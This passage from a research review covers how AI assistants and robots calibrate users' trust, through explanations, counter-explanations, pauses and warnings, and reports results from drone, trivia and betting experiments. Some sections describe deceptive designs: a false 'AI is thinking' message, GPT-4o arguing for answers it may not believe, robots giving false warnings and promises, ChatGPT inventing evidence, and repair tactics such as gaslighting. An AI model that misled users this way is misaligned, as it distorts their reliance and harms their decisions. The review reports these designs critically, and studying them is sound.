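Pred-RC worked better for another participant. It showed 89% confidence on the first image and nothing on the next three, which came from the same set, and the participant correctly left all four to the AI. For two later images from sets the AI had never seen, Pred-RC showed confidences of 9% and 21%, and the participant did both by hand. Fukuchi and Yamada caution that such explanations are made after the fact.

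A fixed quota of cues was useful for the experiment, but the researchers recommend weighing each cue's benefits against its drawbacks. Another program could learn the threshold for giving a cue through trial and error.

### Later systems

In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) predicted reliance with a cognitive model, a program that imitates how people decide from remembered experiences. The model's reliance decisions matched those of people searching images from a drone. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a simpler trigger and changes the assistant's explanations when the user's trust is below 5 or above 8.

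*User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) introduces X-Selector, a successor to Pred-RC that extends prediction from whether people delegate to what they decide. Participants traded shares in a simulation for 60 virtual days, helped by an AI that forecast prices. Each day, X-Selector considered all 512 combinations of showing or hiding nine possible explanations. It showed the combination that it predicted would bring the user's trade closest to the one a separate trading program recommended.

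When the forecasts were right 75% of the time, people with X-Selector followed the recommended trades more closely and generally earned more than people who saw explanations for only the most likely forecast or saw all nine explanations. When the forecasts were right a third of the time, no better than chance, X-Selector did not improve results, and people who saw all the explanations did better. The comparison groups again came from an earlier experiment. Unlike Pred-RC, X-Selector aims to move people towards the AI's decision whether or not they should rely on it, so it cannot recommend caution when the AI is likely to be wrong.

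People also respond differently to the same kind of guidance. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, re-examined an experiment in which a robot emphasised selected explanations with its voice, arm and lights. They sorted the 51 participants into four groups by how they traded. Sixteen followed the recommended trades closely and earned the most, while 14 followed too slowly to avoid sharp losses. Ten traded little but did fairly well. The other 11 traded against the recommendations in the first half and had the worst results. Fukuchi and Yamada suggest stronger guidance for the slow group and weaker guidance for the group that went against it. Because the analysis fixed the number of groups in advance, it does not establish that there are four kinds of user.

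*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) presents an indicator that works without predicting the user's behaviour. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from rewards which option is best in which circumstances. From the facts of a case and the opinions of the person and the AI, the indicator estimates the best decision and marks each opinion as one to trust or not. Because it evaluates both opinions in the same way, it accounts for human ability, which Pred-RC leaves out.

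Henrique and Santos measure miscalibration as the reward a person and an AI could have earned together with the best decisions minus the reward they did earn. If ten decisions are worth one point each and the team gets seven right, miscalibration is 3. This measure counts every lost point as a failure of trust, even when the person and the AI were both wrong, so that trusting either would not have helped.

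In data from three earlier studies, following the indicator would have earned 10% to 38% more reward than the original participants earned. These gains assume that people would follow it, and Henrique and Santos leave testing this with live users to future research. The indicator also marks opinions on every decision, so a working system would still need a rule for when to show it.

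## Explanations, counter-explanations and pauses matched to the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason varied the cue according to how much users said they trusted the AI, whereas Pred-RC always shows the same kind of cue. When users reported low trust, the assistant argued for its advice, and when they reported high trust, it raised doubts about the advice or made them wait.

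### Rating the AI after every question

Each participant worked through 30 problems, and each problem had four steps:

1. The participant chose an answer without help.
2. The AI's answer appeared with a confidence score, and the participant chose a final answer.
3. The program revealed whether the participant and the AI had been right.
4. The participant rated, from 0 to 10, how much they trusted the AI to help with the task, taking all the problems so far into account.

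The rating after one problem determined what the assistant did on the next.

In one task, participants answered school science questions by choosing between the correct answer and the most plausible wrong one. They all had at least an undergraduate degree and were right 67% of the time without help. In the other, doctors chose among four diagnoses for artificial patient records and were right 74% of the time without help. Everyone earned a small fixed fee plus ten cents for each correct final answer.

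The AI was simulated. For each problem, a program drew a confidence score between 50% and 95% and then made the answer correct with that probability, so the scores were well calibrated. Some people answering science questions had an overconfident AI instead, whose answers shown with 80% confidence were right about 70% of the time, according to the published formula. The calibrated AI got 71% of the science questions right and the overconfident one 64%.

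### Errors at high and low trust

The first experiment had no interventions. Sixty people answered science questions, half of them with each AI, and 20 doctors made diagnoses. Srinivasan and Thomason analysed only the problems where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The people answering science questions showed the same pattern, with over-reliance highest at trust ratings of 9 and 10 and under-reliance highest at ratings below 5. The researchers therefore set the assistant to intervene when trust was above 8 or below 5.

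These are correlations, since nobody experimentally varied the participants' trust. Doctors who feel unsure of their own knowledge may both rate the AI highly and defer to it more often, in which case their self-doubt, rather than their trust in the AI, would explain why they defer.

To judge the interventions, Srinivasan and Thomason added the two error rates together and called the sum total inappropriate reliance. For example, someone who rejects 30% of the AI's correct answers and accepts 40% of its wrong ones has a total of 70%. A person who always accepts the AI's answer scores 100%, and so does a person who never accepts it. The total falls below 100% only if people accept correct advice more often than wrong advice:

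total = 100% − (share of correct advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted)

The total error rate is a useful check because a message that only makes people more willing to follow the AI reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, so the total barely changes.

### Supporting explanations at low trust

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a three- or four-sentence explanation for every answer option, right or wrong. One of the researchers checked that each explanation supported its option. When an explanation appeared, participants had to wait 15 seconds before choosing a final answer, a delay meant to encourage reading.

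The experiment had three groups for each kind of task. One group never saw explanations, another saw one whenever the AI disagreed with their first answer, and the adaptive group saw one only when their trust was below 5. Each group answering science questions had 30 people, and each group of doctors had 20.

At low trust, under-reliance was 13% to 31% lower in the adaptive group than in the group without explanations, depending on the task and the AI. Total inappropriate reliance was 9% to 38% lower, and accuracy was 10% to 19% higher. These figures appear to be percentage points, because with two answer options each point of accuracy gained should lower total inappropriate reliance by about two points, and the largest changes fit that ratio.

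If these figures are percentage points, over-reliance must have risen by at least 4 points in the setting where the total fell by only 9, because under-reliance fell by at least 13 in every setting. Some people there were accepting more wrong answers as well as more correct ones, although their accuracy still improved.

The largest gains came with the overconfident AI, which also received the most low trust ratings. That AI was less accurate than the participants, and if its errors were independent of theirs, it was right in only about 47% of disagreements, so their low trust was partly justified. The explanations probably helped by giving people something to judge on each question, since relying more on this AI across all questions would not have made them more accurate.

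Explanations helped less when people saw them at every disagreement. Doctors' decisions were less accurate than with no explanations, and under-reliance at low trust increased among people using the calibrated AI for science questions. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that these people saw many misleading explanations and stopped believing explanations in general. This is plausible, because the assistant defended its wrong answers as fluently as its correct ones. GPT-4o had instructions to make a convincing case for an option even if it did not believe the option was correct.

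The design does not separate the explanation from the 15-second wait. People without explanations could answer at once, so part of the benefit may have come from extra time to think.

### Counter-explanations at high trust

A counter-explanation gives reasons the system's recommendation may be wrong. GPT-4o wrote these too, giving one or two reasons to doubt each option, and the assistant still recommended its answer. The design again had three groups, and the adaptive group saw counter-explanations only when their trust was above 8.

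One of the artificial patients was a seven-year-old with a fever, a hoarse voice, a recent cold and throat pain. The AI correctly diagnosed acute laryngitis. The supporting explanation cited the pain in the right tonsil and windpipe as a sign of inflammation consistent with laryngitis, while the counter-explanation cited the same pain as a possible sign of tonsillitis or pharyngitis. A doctor can weigh those arguments, but someone without medical training would struggle to tell which interpretation of the pain was sound.

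When users' trust was high, over-reliance was 10% to 23% lower in the adaptive group than in the group without counter-explanations. Over-reliance and under-reliance combined were 19% to 36% lower, and accuracy was 8% to 20% higher. In the setting where over-reliance fell least, the combined figure still fell by at least 19%, so under-reliance must have fallen there too, meaning that people who read arguments against the AI's correct answers accepted more of those answers than people who didn't.

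A weak counter-explanation can reassure the reader. On a science question about which property makes water a good solvent for salts, the AI correctly answered that it was water's strong polarity. The counter-explanation was that a low pH might help some salts dissolve, but pure water has a neutral pH. A participant who noticed this had a good reason to accept the AI's answer.

Showing counter-explanations at every disagreement was less effective. With the overconfident AI, high-trust users who saw them did worse on every measure than those who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people read counter-explanations less closely when they always appear.

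### Other evidence on arguing both sides

Other studies have shown people arguments for and against an answer without measuring their trust. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether claims based on Wikipedia articles were true. Some saw an explanation from ChatGPT, which gave the correct verdict on 78% of the claims. Others saw ChatGPT's arguments for both sides without a verdict.

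| Participants saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| One explanation with a verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Showing arguments for both sides raised accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when the verdict was right. By these figures, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong on more than 40% of the claims, and ChatGPT was wrong on 22%. Each group had only 16 people, so the 40% threshold is uncertain. Participants who read Wikipedia passages instead did about as well as those who saw both sides, but took much longer than those who read a single explanation.

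This helps explain why the timing mattered in the trust experiments. On the science questions, if the errors were independent, the calibrated AI was wrong in about 45% of the disagreements but only 29% of all questions. Giving counter-explanations only during disagreements therefore limits them to cases where doubt is more often justified, even if the assistant ignores the user's trust.

Si and colleagues also read participants' reasons for their judgements. In about 42% of cases, people compared how convincing the two sides were. In 27%, both sides supported the same conclusion because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the other one. That failure was informative, much like the weak objection about water. But ChatGPT could also invent evidence. To support a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, it wrote that he ranked third in career wins, when he ranked fifth.

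Arguing both sides does not always reduce over-reliance. In an experiment in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who saw the AI's suggestion compared with an alternative over-relied about as much as people who saw only reasons for the suggestion. Whenever the AI's suggestion was wrong, the alternative was even worse, so the comparison favoured the wrong suggestion. When people had already made a choice, the explanation told them why it was inferior to the AI's, which may have been more persuasive and cancelled the usual benefit of deciding first. A counter-explanation avoids this problem because it criticises the AI's choice instead.

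### Both kinds of explanation in one session

The experiments so far tested each kind of explanation separately. The same user's trust can be too low at one time and too high at another, so Srinivasan and Thomason also tested an assistant that used both kinds. It gave supporting explanations when the user's trust rating was below 5, counter-explanations when it was above 8, and neither in between. On both tasks, the benefits at low and high trust were similar to those in the separate experiments, so combining the explanations does not seem to have made either kind less effective.

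### Pauses

Forcing people to wait takes less work than giving them an explanation, and it avoids the risk that the explanation is misleading. Srinivasan and Thomason tested two kinds of pause on the science questions with the calibrated AI.

When their trust was high, participants saw the AI's answer with a request to consider it carefully, and had to wait ten seconds before making a final choice. Total inappropriate reliance fell and accuracy rose.

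At low trust, a message reading "The AI is thinking..." appeared for ten seconds before the AI's answer. This did little to reduce the total, even when trust was low. Participants had no advice to think about during the wait, so the pause could only help by making the answer seem more carefully produced. At high trust, the pause came after the answer, when participants had something to reconsider. Nobody tested this later pause on people with low trust, so the results do not show that pauses work only for over-trust.

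The "thinking" message was also false. The answers came from a random draw before the session, and no reasoning took place during the ten seconds. Had the message worked, it would have raised trust by misleading people about how the AI reached its answer, regardless of the AI's reliability. Srinivasan and Thomason write that they do not condone using information about a user's trust to misrepresent the AI's beliefs. By that standard, their message is hard to defend outside an experiment. A real assistant that shows a progress message while it computes would not have this problem.

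### A test with a real language model

In the last intervention experiment, LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave the advice on the science questions. It answered each question ten times, writing out its reasoning each time. The assistant recommended the most common answer, and the confidence score was the share of attempts that reached that answer, so seven out of ten gave 70%.

The explanations came from the same ten attempts. At low trust, the assistant showed the reasoning from an attempt that supported the recommendation. At high trust, it showed the reasoning from an attempt that had reached the other answer, if there was one. Thirty people had this assistant, and 30 others saw no explanations. The table covers their disagreements with the model:

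| Trust | Measure | No explanations | Adaptive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 or above 8 | Accuracy | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Total inappropriate reliance | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Below 5 | Under-reliance | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 | Over-reliance | 56.4% | 42.4% |

By the formula above, people without explanations accepted correct advice 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong advice. With adaptive explanations, the difference was 31.8 points.

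One advantage of this version over the GPT-4o explanations is that it raised doubts only when the model's ten attempts disagreed, which is a rough sign that the answer may be wrong. If all ten agreed, the model had no argument for the other answer, so the assistant gave no counter-explanation. The test had no group that always saw explanations, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from matching them to trust.

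### Estimating trust without asking

Few people would rate an assistant after every answer, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate the ratings from the record of each session. They used 45 sessions to fit the methods and 30 others to test them. One method took the AI's accuracy over the last five problems, and another took the difference between the AI's accuracy and the user's so far. A third kept a running score:

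new score = r × (+1 if the AI was right, −1 if it was wrong) + (1 − r) × old score

The score starts at 0, and r sets how quickly old results lose influence. With r at 0.2, three correct answers in a row raise the score to about 0.49, and a wrong answer then lowers it to 0.19. A variant weighted each result by the AI's stated confidence. The last method was a regression model that learned how ratings changed from one problem to the next.

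The estimates correlated with the real ratings at between 0.25 and 0.51, but they were worse at finding the moments when the assistant should intervene. Srinivasan and Thomason measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged moments that were genuine with the share of genuine moments that were flagged. No method scored above 0.5 out of 1 for either low or high trust. An assistant using these estimates would often intervene at the wrong time, so its results would be closer to those of the group that saw explanations constantly.

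The first four methods use only how often the AI and the user were right. They leave out whether the user followed the advice, which the drone experiments used for detection. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that a better estimate would need to include the user's self-confidence, experience with AI and knowledge of the task.

### What a trust rating leaves out

In all these experiments, the assistant intervened based only on the user's trust. It did not check whether that trust matched its reliability on the question, so it could intervene against trust that was justified.

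Suppose a participant who is right 67% of the time disagrees with the calibrated AI, and the two make errors independently. The AI is right in about 82% of such disagreements when its confidence is 90%, and in about 38% when its confidence is 55%. A participant with a trust rating of 9 gets a counter-explanation at both confidence levels, although they should usually accept the AI's answer when its confidence is 90%. A participant with a rating of 3 gets a supporting explanation at both levels, although they should usually reject the AI's answer when its confidence is 55%.

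The remedy Srinivasan and Thomason propose is to combine the user's trust rating with the AI's confidence and an estimate of the user's own ability. They note that high trust may do little harm when the AI is much more accurate than the user. Ma and colleagues' designs, which compared the AI's likely accuracy with the user's but did not use a trust rating, reduced over-trust without causing under-trust.

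Self-reported trust also predicts behavior imperfectly. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had 298 people decide with an AI's help whether university students were likely to drop out. The correlation between trust on a questionnaire and the rate of agreement with the AI was only 0.25. That figure compares different people after a whole session, while a rating that one person updates after every problem may better predict their next decision. But people also use scales differently, so one participant may give a 9 for the same level of trust that another rates a 7.

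Asking people to rate their trust did not seem to change their behaviour. In a check on the science questions, final accuracy was 61.9% for people who gave ratings and 60.2% for people who were not asked, and the two groups had similar error rates.

All participants in the trust experiments answered before they saw the advice. Earlier studies had found that deciding first reduces over-reliance, but in the dropout study the odds of accepting wrong advice were about 1.6 times as high for people who decided first as for people who saw the advice immediately. Explanations were associated with slightly higher reported trust among people who decided first and slightly lower reported trust among the others. The benefits of matching explanations to trust may therefore not carry over to assistants that simply answer a question, where the user also gives no first answer that could reveal a disagreement.

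The program told participants after every problem whether they and the AI had been right. In a clinic, the correct diagnosis may not be known for weeks, if ever. Srinivasan and Thomason expect that without this feedback people would still adjust their trust, but by comparing the AI's answers with their own possibly mistaken judgement. Doctors who are wrong about a disease would then lose trust in an AI that is right about it, and their trust rating would be a less reliable measure of the AI's accuracy.

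The results also rest on few decisions. With 30 questions each and independent errors, a person would disagree with the calibrated AI about 13 times, and the AI would be wrong in about six of those cases. Only some of them would fall at high or low trust. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled decisions across people, so a participant who was distrustful throughout counts many times in the low-trust results, while others may not count at all. The trends were similar when they averaged by person and kept only people with at least three relevant decisions, but most groups then had fewer than ten people for each error rate and fewer than five for the total.

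Total inappropriate reliance also weights over-reliance and under-reliance equally, although a company that makes an assistant for doctors could be liable for wrong diagnoses that doctors accept. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest weighting each error by its consequences, much as Okamura's expected-utility rule does, and training the assistant to intervene accordingly.

They also recommend telling users that the assistant is tracking their trust, but their experiments did not test what happens when users know this. Someone who learns that a rating of 9 brings objections and a delay could report an 8 instead.

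## Lowering trust compared with raising it

A trust calibration cue can encourage people to rely on a system less or more. Some evidence suggests that people respond more readily to cues that encourage less reliance, but this evidence mixes three separate questions: how trust rises and falls with experience, whether people change their behaviour after a cue, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. People can lose trust in a system quickly and still ignore a warning about it, and a small change in behaviour can do more good than a large one if it prevents worse mistakes.

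### The alternating-weather experiment

In the pothole experiment the weather only got worse, so the cues could only correct over-trust. In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) had the weather change in both directions. Their study is the second drone experiment in Okamura's dissertation. Each of the 70 participants inspected 24 checkpoints, and the weather changed after every eight. Half of them had clear weather, then a storm, then clear weather again, while the other half began and ended in a storm, with clear weather in between.

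Everyone could see the reliability indicator. Some people in each half also received the written cue from the first experiment when the program detected over-trust or under-trust. Participants had 20 minutes and took about nine on average, so they had less reason to hurry than in the first experiment. The table gives the share of checkpoints they inspected by hand.

| Order of weather | Cues | People | First eight | Middle eight | Last eight |
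|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, storm, clear | No | 17 | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Clear, storm, clear | Yes | 18 | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, clear, storm | No | 21 | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, clear, storm | Yes | 14 | 45% | 22% | 71% |

When the weather started clear and turned stormy, people with cues increased their manual inspections by 31 percentage points, compared with 5 points for people without cues. When it started stormy and cleared, people with cues cut their manual inspections by 23 points, compared with 14 points for people without cues. The difference between the groups was 26 points in the first case and 9 points in the second.

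The net shift was almost three times as large for over-trust as for under-trust, but chance could easily explain the difference. Okamura and Yamada's published test statistics imply standard errors of about 12 points for the over-trust shift and 13 for the under-trust shift. The shifts differ by 17 points, with a standard error of about 18. Okamura and Yamada tested only whether choices changed within each group, not whether people with cues changed more than people without them.

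The cues' effect on over-trust also depended on when the storm came. People who started in a storm inspected by hand about as often with cues (45% of the time) as without them (46%). The cues may have helped mainly people who had just spent eight checkpoints with a reliable drone.

### Unequal stakes

People also had less to gain from obeying under-trust cues than over-trust cues. Obeying an under-trust cue in clear weather raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, from 83% by hand to 88% with the drone. Obeying an over-trust cue in the storm raised it by about 29 points, from 50% with the drone to 79% by hand. Over eight checkpoints, those gains amount to about 0.4 and 2.3 more correct inspections, respectively.

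Participants did not know these exact figures, only the 75% that the instructions gave for manual inspection and the reading on the indicator. If the indicator showed the true rates, the drone would have seemed 13 points better than a person in clear weather and 25 points worse in the storm. This imbalance is smaller than the real one, but it still gave people more reason to follow the storm cue.

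People also received more cues about over-trust than under-trust because over-trust was the more common mistake. The sentence appeared at 31% of checkpoints in storms and 15% in clear weather, or about 2.5 cues per storm and 1.2 per clear spell.

For the same reason, the cues had more over-trust than under-trust to correct. In the storm that followed a clear spell, people without cues wrongly chose "Auto" at 72% of checkpoints and people with cues at 50%. In the clear spell that followed a storm, people without cues wrongly chose "Manual" at 32% of checkpoints and people with cues at 22%. The group with cues made about 31% fewer wrong choices in both cases, so by this measure the cues worked equally well in both directions.

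The inspection results are inconclusive. People with cues had a higher d′ than people without them, both in the storm after a clear spell (1.29 against 1.02) and in the clear spell after a storm (1.47 against 1.39). But the two groups' d′ scores differed by more (0.35) in the opening storm, when they chose manual inspection almost equally often.

The stakes were closer to equal in Okamura's continuous-flight experiment, with gaps of 11 to 13 points between person and autopilot in both kinds of weather, and the cues mainly reduced under-trust. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but together they give little reason to think that cues correct over-trust more easily than under-trust when the stakes are equal.

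### Failures move trust more than successes

Research on trust ratings also suggests that trust is easier to lower than to raise. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a 1992 experiment in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant and rate their trust after each of 60 trials. Trust rose mildly while a pump worked properly and fell sharply after it failed on trials 26 and 40.

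People may react strongly to two failures in 60 trials because such rare failures surprise them. Yang and colleagues therefore tested an aid that failed more often. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures, then completed 40 trials in which they had to say which of two pictures they had seen. In each trial they chose, received the aid's recommendation, chose again and learned whether their final answer was right. They then rated their trust, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and its failures still changed trust more than its successes did.

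The aid's failures also lowered trust more when the person's final answer was wrong, and its successes raised trust more when the person's own first choice had been wrong. The largest losses of trust came after people had already answered wrongly, which is too late when a single mistake is serious. A cue that arrives before the mistake is therefore still useful, even if people readily lose trust after it.

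Trust can grow overall even when each failure lowers it more than each success raises it. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) distinguishes this imbalance from the cumulative effect, which depends on how often failures happen and whether there is a way to repair trust. Suppose each success adds one point of trust and each failure removes five. Over ten tasks, a system that is right 90% of the time gains 9 points and loses 5, so trust grows. A system that is right 80% of the time gains 8 and loses 10, so trust falls. With these numbers, trust grows whenever the system is right more than about 83% of the time, so people can still come to over-trust a good but imperfect system.

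This imbalance cannot explain the drone results, because participants there never learned whether an inspection was correct and so had no failures to react to.

### How long a few confident errors last

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, measured how people recover from an AI's high-confidence errors. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence score. They said whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and found out whether they had won. The questions were based on invented facts, so participants could not know the answers or look them up.

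In its normal mode, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong, so the score was a useful guide to whether an answer was right. After ten normal questions, some participants got a run of wrong answers with confidence above 70%. The AI then returned to normal for the rest of the session. The table shows the results for runs of different lengths.

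| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Judgements correct, up to question 40 | Judgements correct, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single confident error by the AI did not cause a statistically significant drop in participants' bets. After five such errors, participants were still betting about a fifth less than the control group at the end of the session, at least 25 normal questions later. By then they had relearned how to read the confidence scores and judged the AI's answers nearly as accurately as the control group (90% against 92%), but their lower bets lost them money.

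The bets in this experiment are an imperfect measure of trust. People bet on their own judgement of the answer, so a 10-cent bet that the AI was wrong would count as high trust. The bets are better evidence of how much people trusted the confidence score. The sessions were also short, averaging less than seven minutes, and Dhuliawala and colleagues think longer gaps between uses might weaken strong feelings of trust or mistrust.

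Underconfidence also reduced earnings. Another group saw five correct answers with confidence scores between 10% and 40%. Their bets fell less than those of people who saw five confident errors, but their earnings dropped almost as much. Afterwards, the control group earned about 5.2 cents per question, the group that saw underconfident answers 4.2, and the group that saw confident errors 4.0.

### How often each mistake happens and what it costs

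If people lose trust quickly and regain it slowly, under-reliance might become more common than over-reliance. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) found more under-reliance in *AI, Take the Wheel*, a study of 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI teammates. On one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, saw the suggestions of two AIs, and then gave its final answer. Teams that began with a wrong answer failed to adopt a correct AI suggestion 3.9% of the time, while teams that began with a right answer gave it up for a wrong AI suggestion 1.7% of the time.

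The under-reliance rate covers only cases where an AI could have helped, while the over-reliance rate covers every case where the team started out right, including those where both AIs agreed with it and nothing could have misled it. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned their correct answer more than 10% of the time. The counts are also small, at roughly 20 cases of under-reliance and 10 of over-reliance if the published shares are applied to the 1,440 recorded decisions.

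On another type of question, the AIs could answer on their own, and the teams decided whether to mute them. One AI interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team muted the AI at once. But about 73% of muting decisions came later than the best moment, when the AI might already have lost the team points. Another 18% came too early, by an average of 9.8 questions in a round of 20. Gor and colleagues conclude that over-reliance was more frequent here and under-reliance more severe. They also report that muting came 3.4 questions too early on average, which does not fit the other figures, since those imply an average of at most about 1.8.

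The same players relied too little on AI when they weighed a suggestion, and usually relied on it for too long when they let it act alone. A designer cannot assume which mistake is more common without looking at the kind of decision.

The harm done by over-trust and under-trust also depends on the task. *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) associates over-trust with accidents and under-trust with wasted effort and uneven workloads. Dhuliawala and colleagues give the example of cancer detection, where having a doctor examine the images is less of a burden than a wrong diagnosis. Suppose a system is wrong on 3% of scans, a doctor's check catches 80% of those errors, and a missed error is 50 times as bad as the burden of a check. Checking a scan then prevents, on average, 0.03 × 0.8 × 50 = 1.2 times as much harm as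 the burden it adds, so it is worthwhile even though the system is right 97% of the time. If an error were only ten times as bad as a check, the figure would be 0.24 and checking would waste the doctor's time.

Under-trust can do more harm than over-trust, even in medicine. A doctor who wrongly rejects a system's report of a tumour may leave a cancer untreated, which is worse than the unnecessary tests that follow from wrongly accepting one. A cue that accounts for these harms would therefore have to depend on what the system is recommending as well as on how much the person trusts it.

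### Trust dampening and trust repair

De Visser and colleagues use the term trust dampening for what a machine does to reduce trust in itself, and trust repair for what it does to restore trust. Dampening is for when a machine has made a lucky guess or a mistake that nobody noticed. The machine might warn that it may perform badly in current conditions, express less confidence, ask for help, or show people what a failure looks like. Repair usually follows a mistake that people noticed, and takes the form of an apology, an explanation or a promise to do better.

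A machine can also dampen trust before a failure, if it can predict one. De Visser and colleagues set out the possible outcomes in the manner of an alarm:

| | A failure follows | No failure follows |
|---|---|---|
| The machine lowers expectations | It can refer back to its warning | It has talked itself down needlessly, and trust may fall over time |
| The machine gives no warning | It needs to repair trust | It needs to do nothing |

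Their article proposes a theory but does not test it. It lists 15 methods for repairing trust and six for dampening it. Some of the repair methods would raise trust by misleading people, such as denying responsibility, blaming someone else, or "gas-lighting", defined in the list as stating that no error occurred. A system that used them could restore a user's trust but leave it badly calibrated.

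Even honest attempts to repair trust have had mixed results. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) cites a review by Esterwood and Robert, which found that apologies worked better soon after the mistake, explanations worked less well after severe mistakes, and no method was consistently best. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports a laboratory study with students in which participants who were optimistic about robots dismissed single errors and were largely indifferent to apologies, while pessimistic participants wanted to see the robot correct its behaviour.

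*Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* tested messages meant to lower or raise trust in an online search-and-rescue game. In each of ten rounds, a robot searched part of a building, and the participant decided whether to add its finds to the team's score before seeing them. One robot gained points in every round and another lost them. After the third round, the good robot began to warn that it would not identify targets accurately in the next round, while the bad robot apologised and promised to improve.

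The first warning cut the number of people who accepted the good robot's finds from 23 to 13, and the first apology raised the number who accepted the bad robot's finds from 10 to 18. Participants began to ignore the messages after two rounds. The article describes the results as preliminary and does not give the size of each group, so the two changes do not show whether it is easier to lower trust or to raise it.

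Both messages were false. The good robot earned 300 points in the round after its warning, and the bad robot lost another 100 after its promise. Both cues shifted people's reliance in the direction the designers intended, which was away from what the robot's performance justified. Evidence that a cue changes trust is therefore only weak evidence that it calibrates trust.

Other results are mixed too. In *Adjust for Trust*, explanations helped both people with high trust and people with low trust. A pause to reconsider also helped people with high trust, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did little for people with low trust. Ding and colleagues note that most calibration systems borrow explanation and correction from research on trust repair. They suspect that methods for winning trust back may be a poor choice for someone who already trusts the system too much.

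### The case for a system that plays down its own reliability

Systems can detect some errors that users cannot. A user who cannot see the lens, the sensor readings or the model's uncertainty has no reason to doubt a plausible answer. If the system detects a problem but gives no warning, the user is left to rely on an output despite evidence that it may be wrong.

A warning may also protect trust in the long run. In the betting experiment, the control group saw about 18 wrong answers in 60 questions, and their bets rose early and stayed high. People who saw five confident errors saw only three or four more wrong answers in total than the control group, but their bets were still reduced at the end. The main difference was that the control group's wrong answers came with low confidence scores. An AI that gives low confidence scores to the answers most likely to be wrong can be wrong quite often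 and remain useful.

That argument depends on predicting when the AI is wrong. In the same experiment, the normal AI's scores were designed to separate right from wrong answers well, and few real systems do so as reliably.

### Objections to lowering trust

The most immediate objection to lowering trust is that people lose the benefit of a good system. In the betting experiment, five correct answers with low confidence scores reduced earnings by about a fifth. Ten of the 23 people who had been using the good robot in the search game stopped after its unfounded warning. In Li and colleagues' experiment with city photographs, telling people that an AI was overconfident reduced misuse but increased disuse by nearly as much. A designer can accept some of this loss where over-reliance is dangerous, but where under-reliance is equally harmful, the loss may cancel the gain.

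Distrust can also spread beyond the cases that warrant it. Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia and mathematics questions and had the AI make confident errors on only one kind. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other, where the AI had behaved normally. Warning users about one weakness might have the same effect, but the experiment did not test warnings.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) distinguishes people who rely on a system at the wrong rate from people who cannot tell when its advice is worth following. General warnings can correct the rate, but they don't help people tell good advice from bad. The article argues that interventions should help people verify the system's recommendations. Narrow controls may also limit the damage when people lose trust in a system. In the trivia tournament, a team that muted an AI still saw its suggestions on the questions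 the team answered together, so the team could keep using the AI's knowledge while distrusting its judgement about when to answer.

Companies may have little commercial reason to lower trust in their own products. According to *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026), designers originally raised trust to encourage people to adopt and engage with technology, and excessive trust became a concern later. If a warning makes people use a system less, a company that earns money from that use loses revenue, while much of the benefit goes to the user. Webb and Hunt report that most research has focused on building, maintaining and repairing trust, which fits this explanation. Researchers may equally have chosen these topics because a visible failure followed by an apology is easier to study than trust in a system that has not yet failed.

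None of these experiments measured how companies behave, so the objection rests on reasoning about incentives. The betting results are some evidence against it, because they suggest that a company whose system makes confident errors may lose its users' trust for a long time. But users lose trust only if they find out about the errors, so where nobody checks the answers, a confident error does the company no harm until the consequences appear. Evidence about under-reliance can serve the same commercial interest, and Gor and colleagues warn that others could misuse their finding to encourage blind trust in AI.

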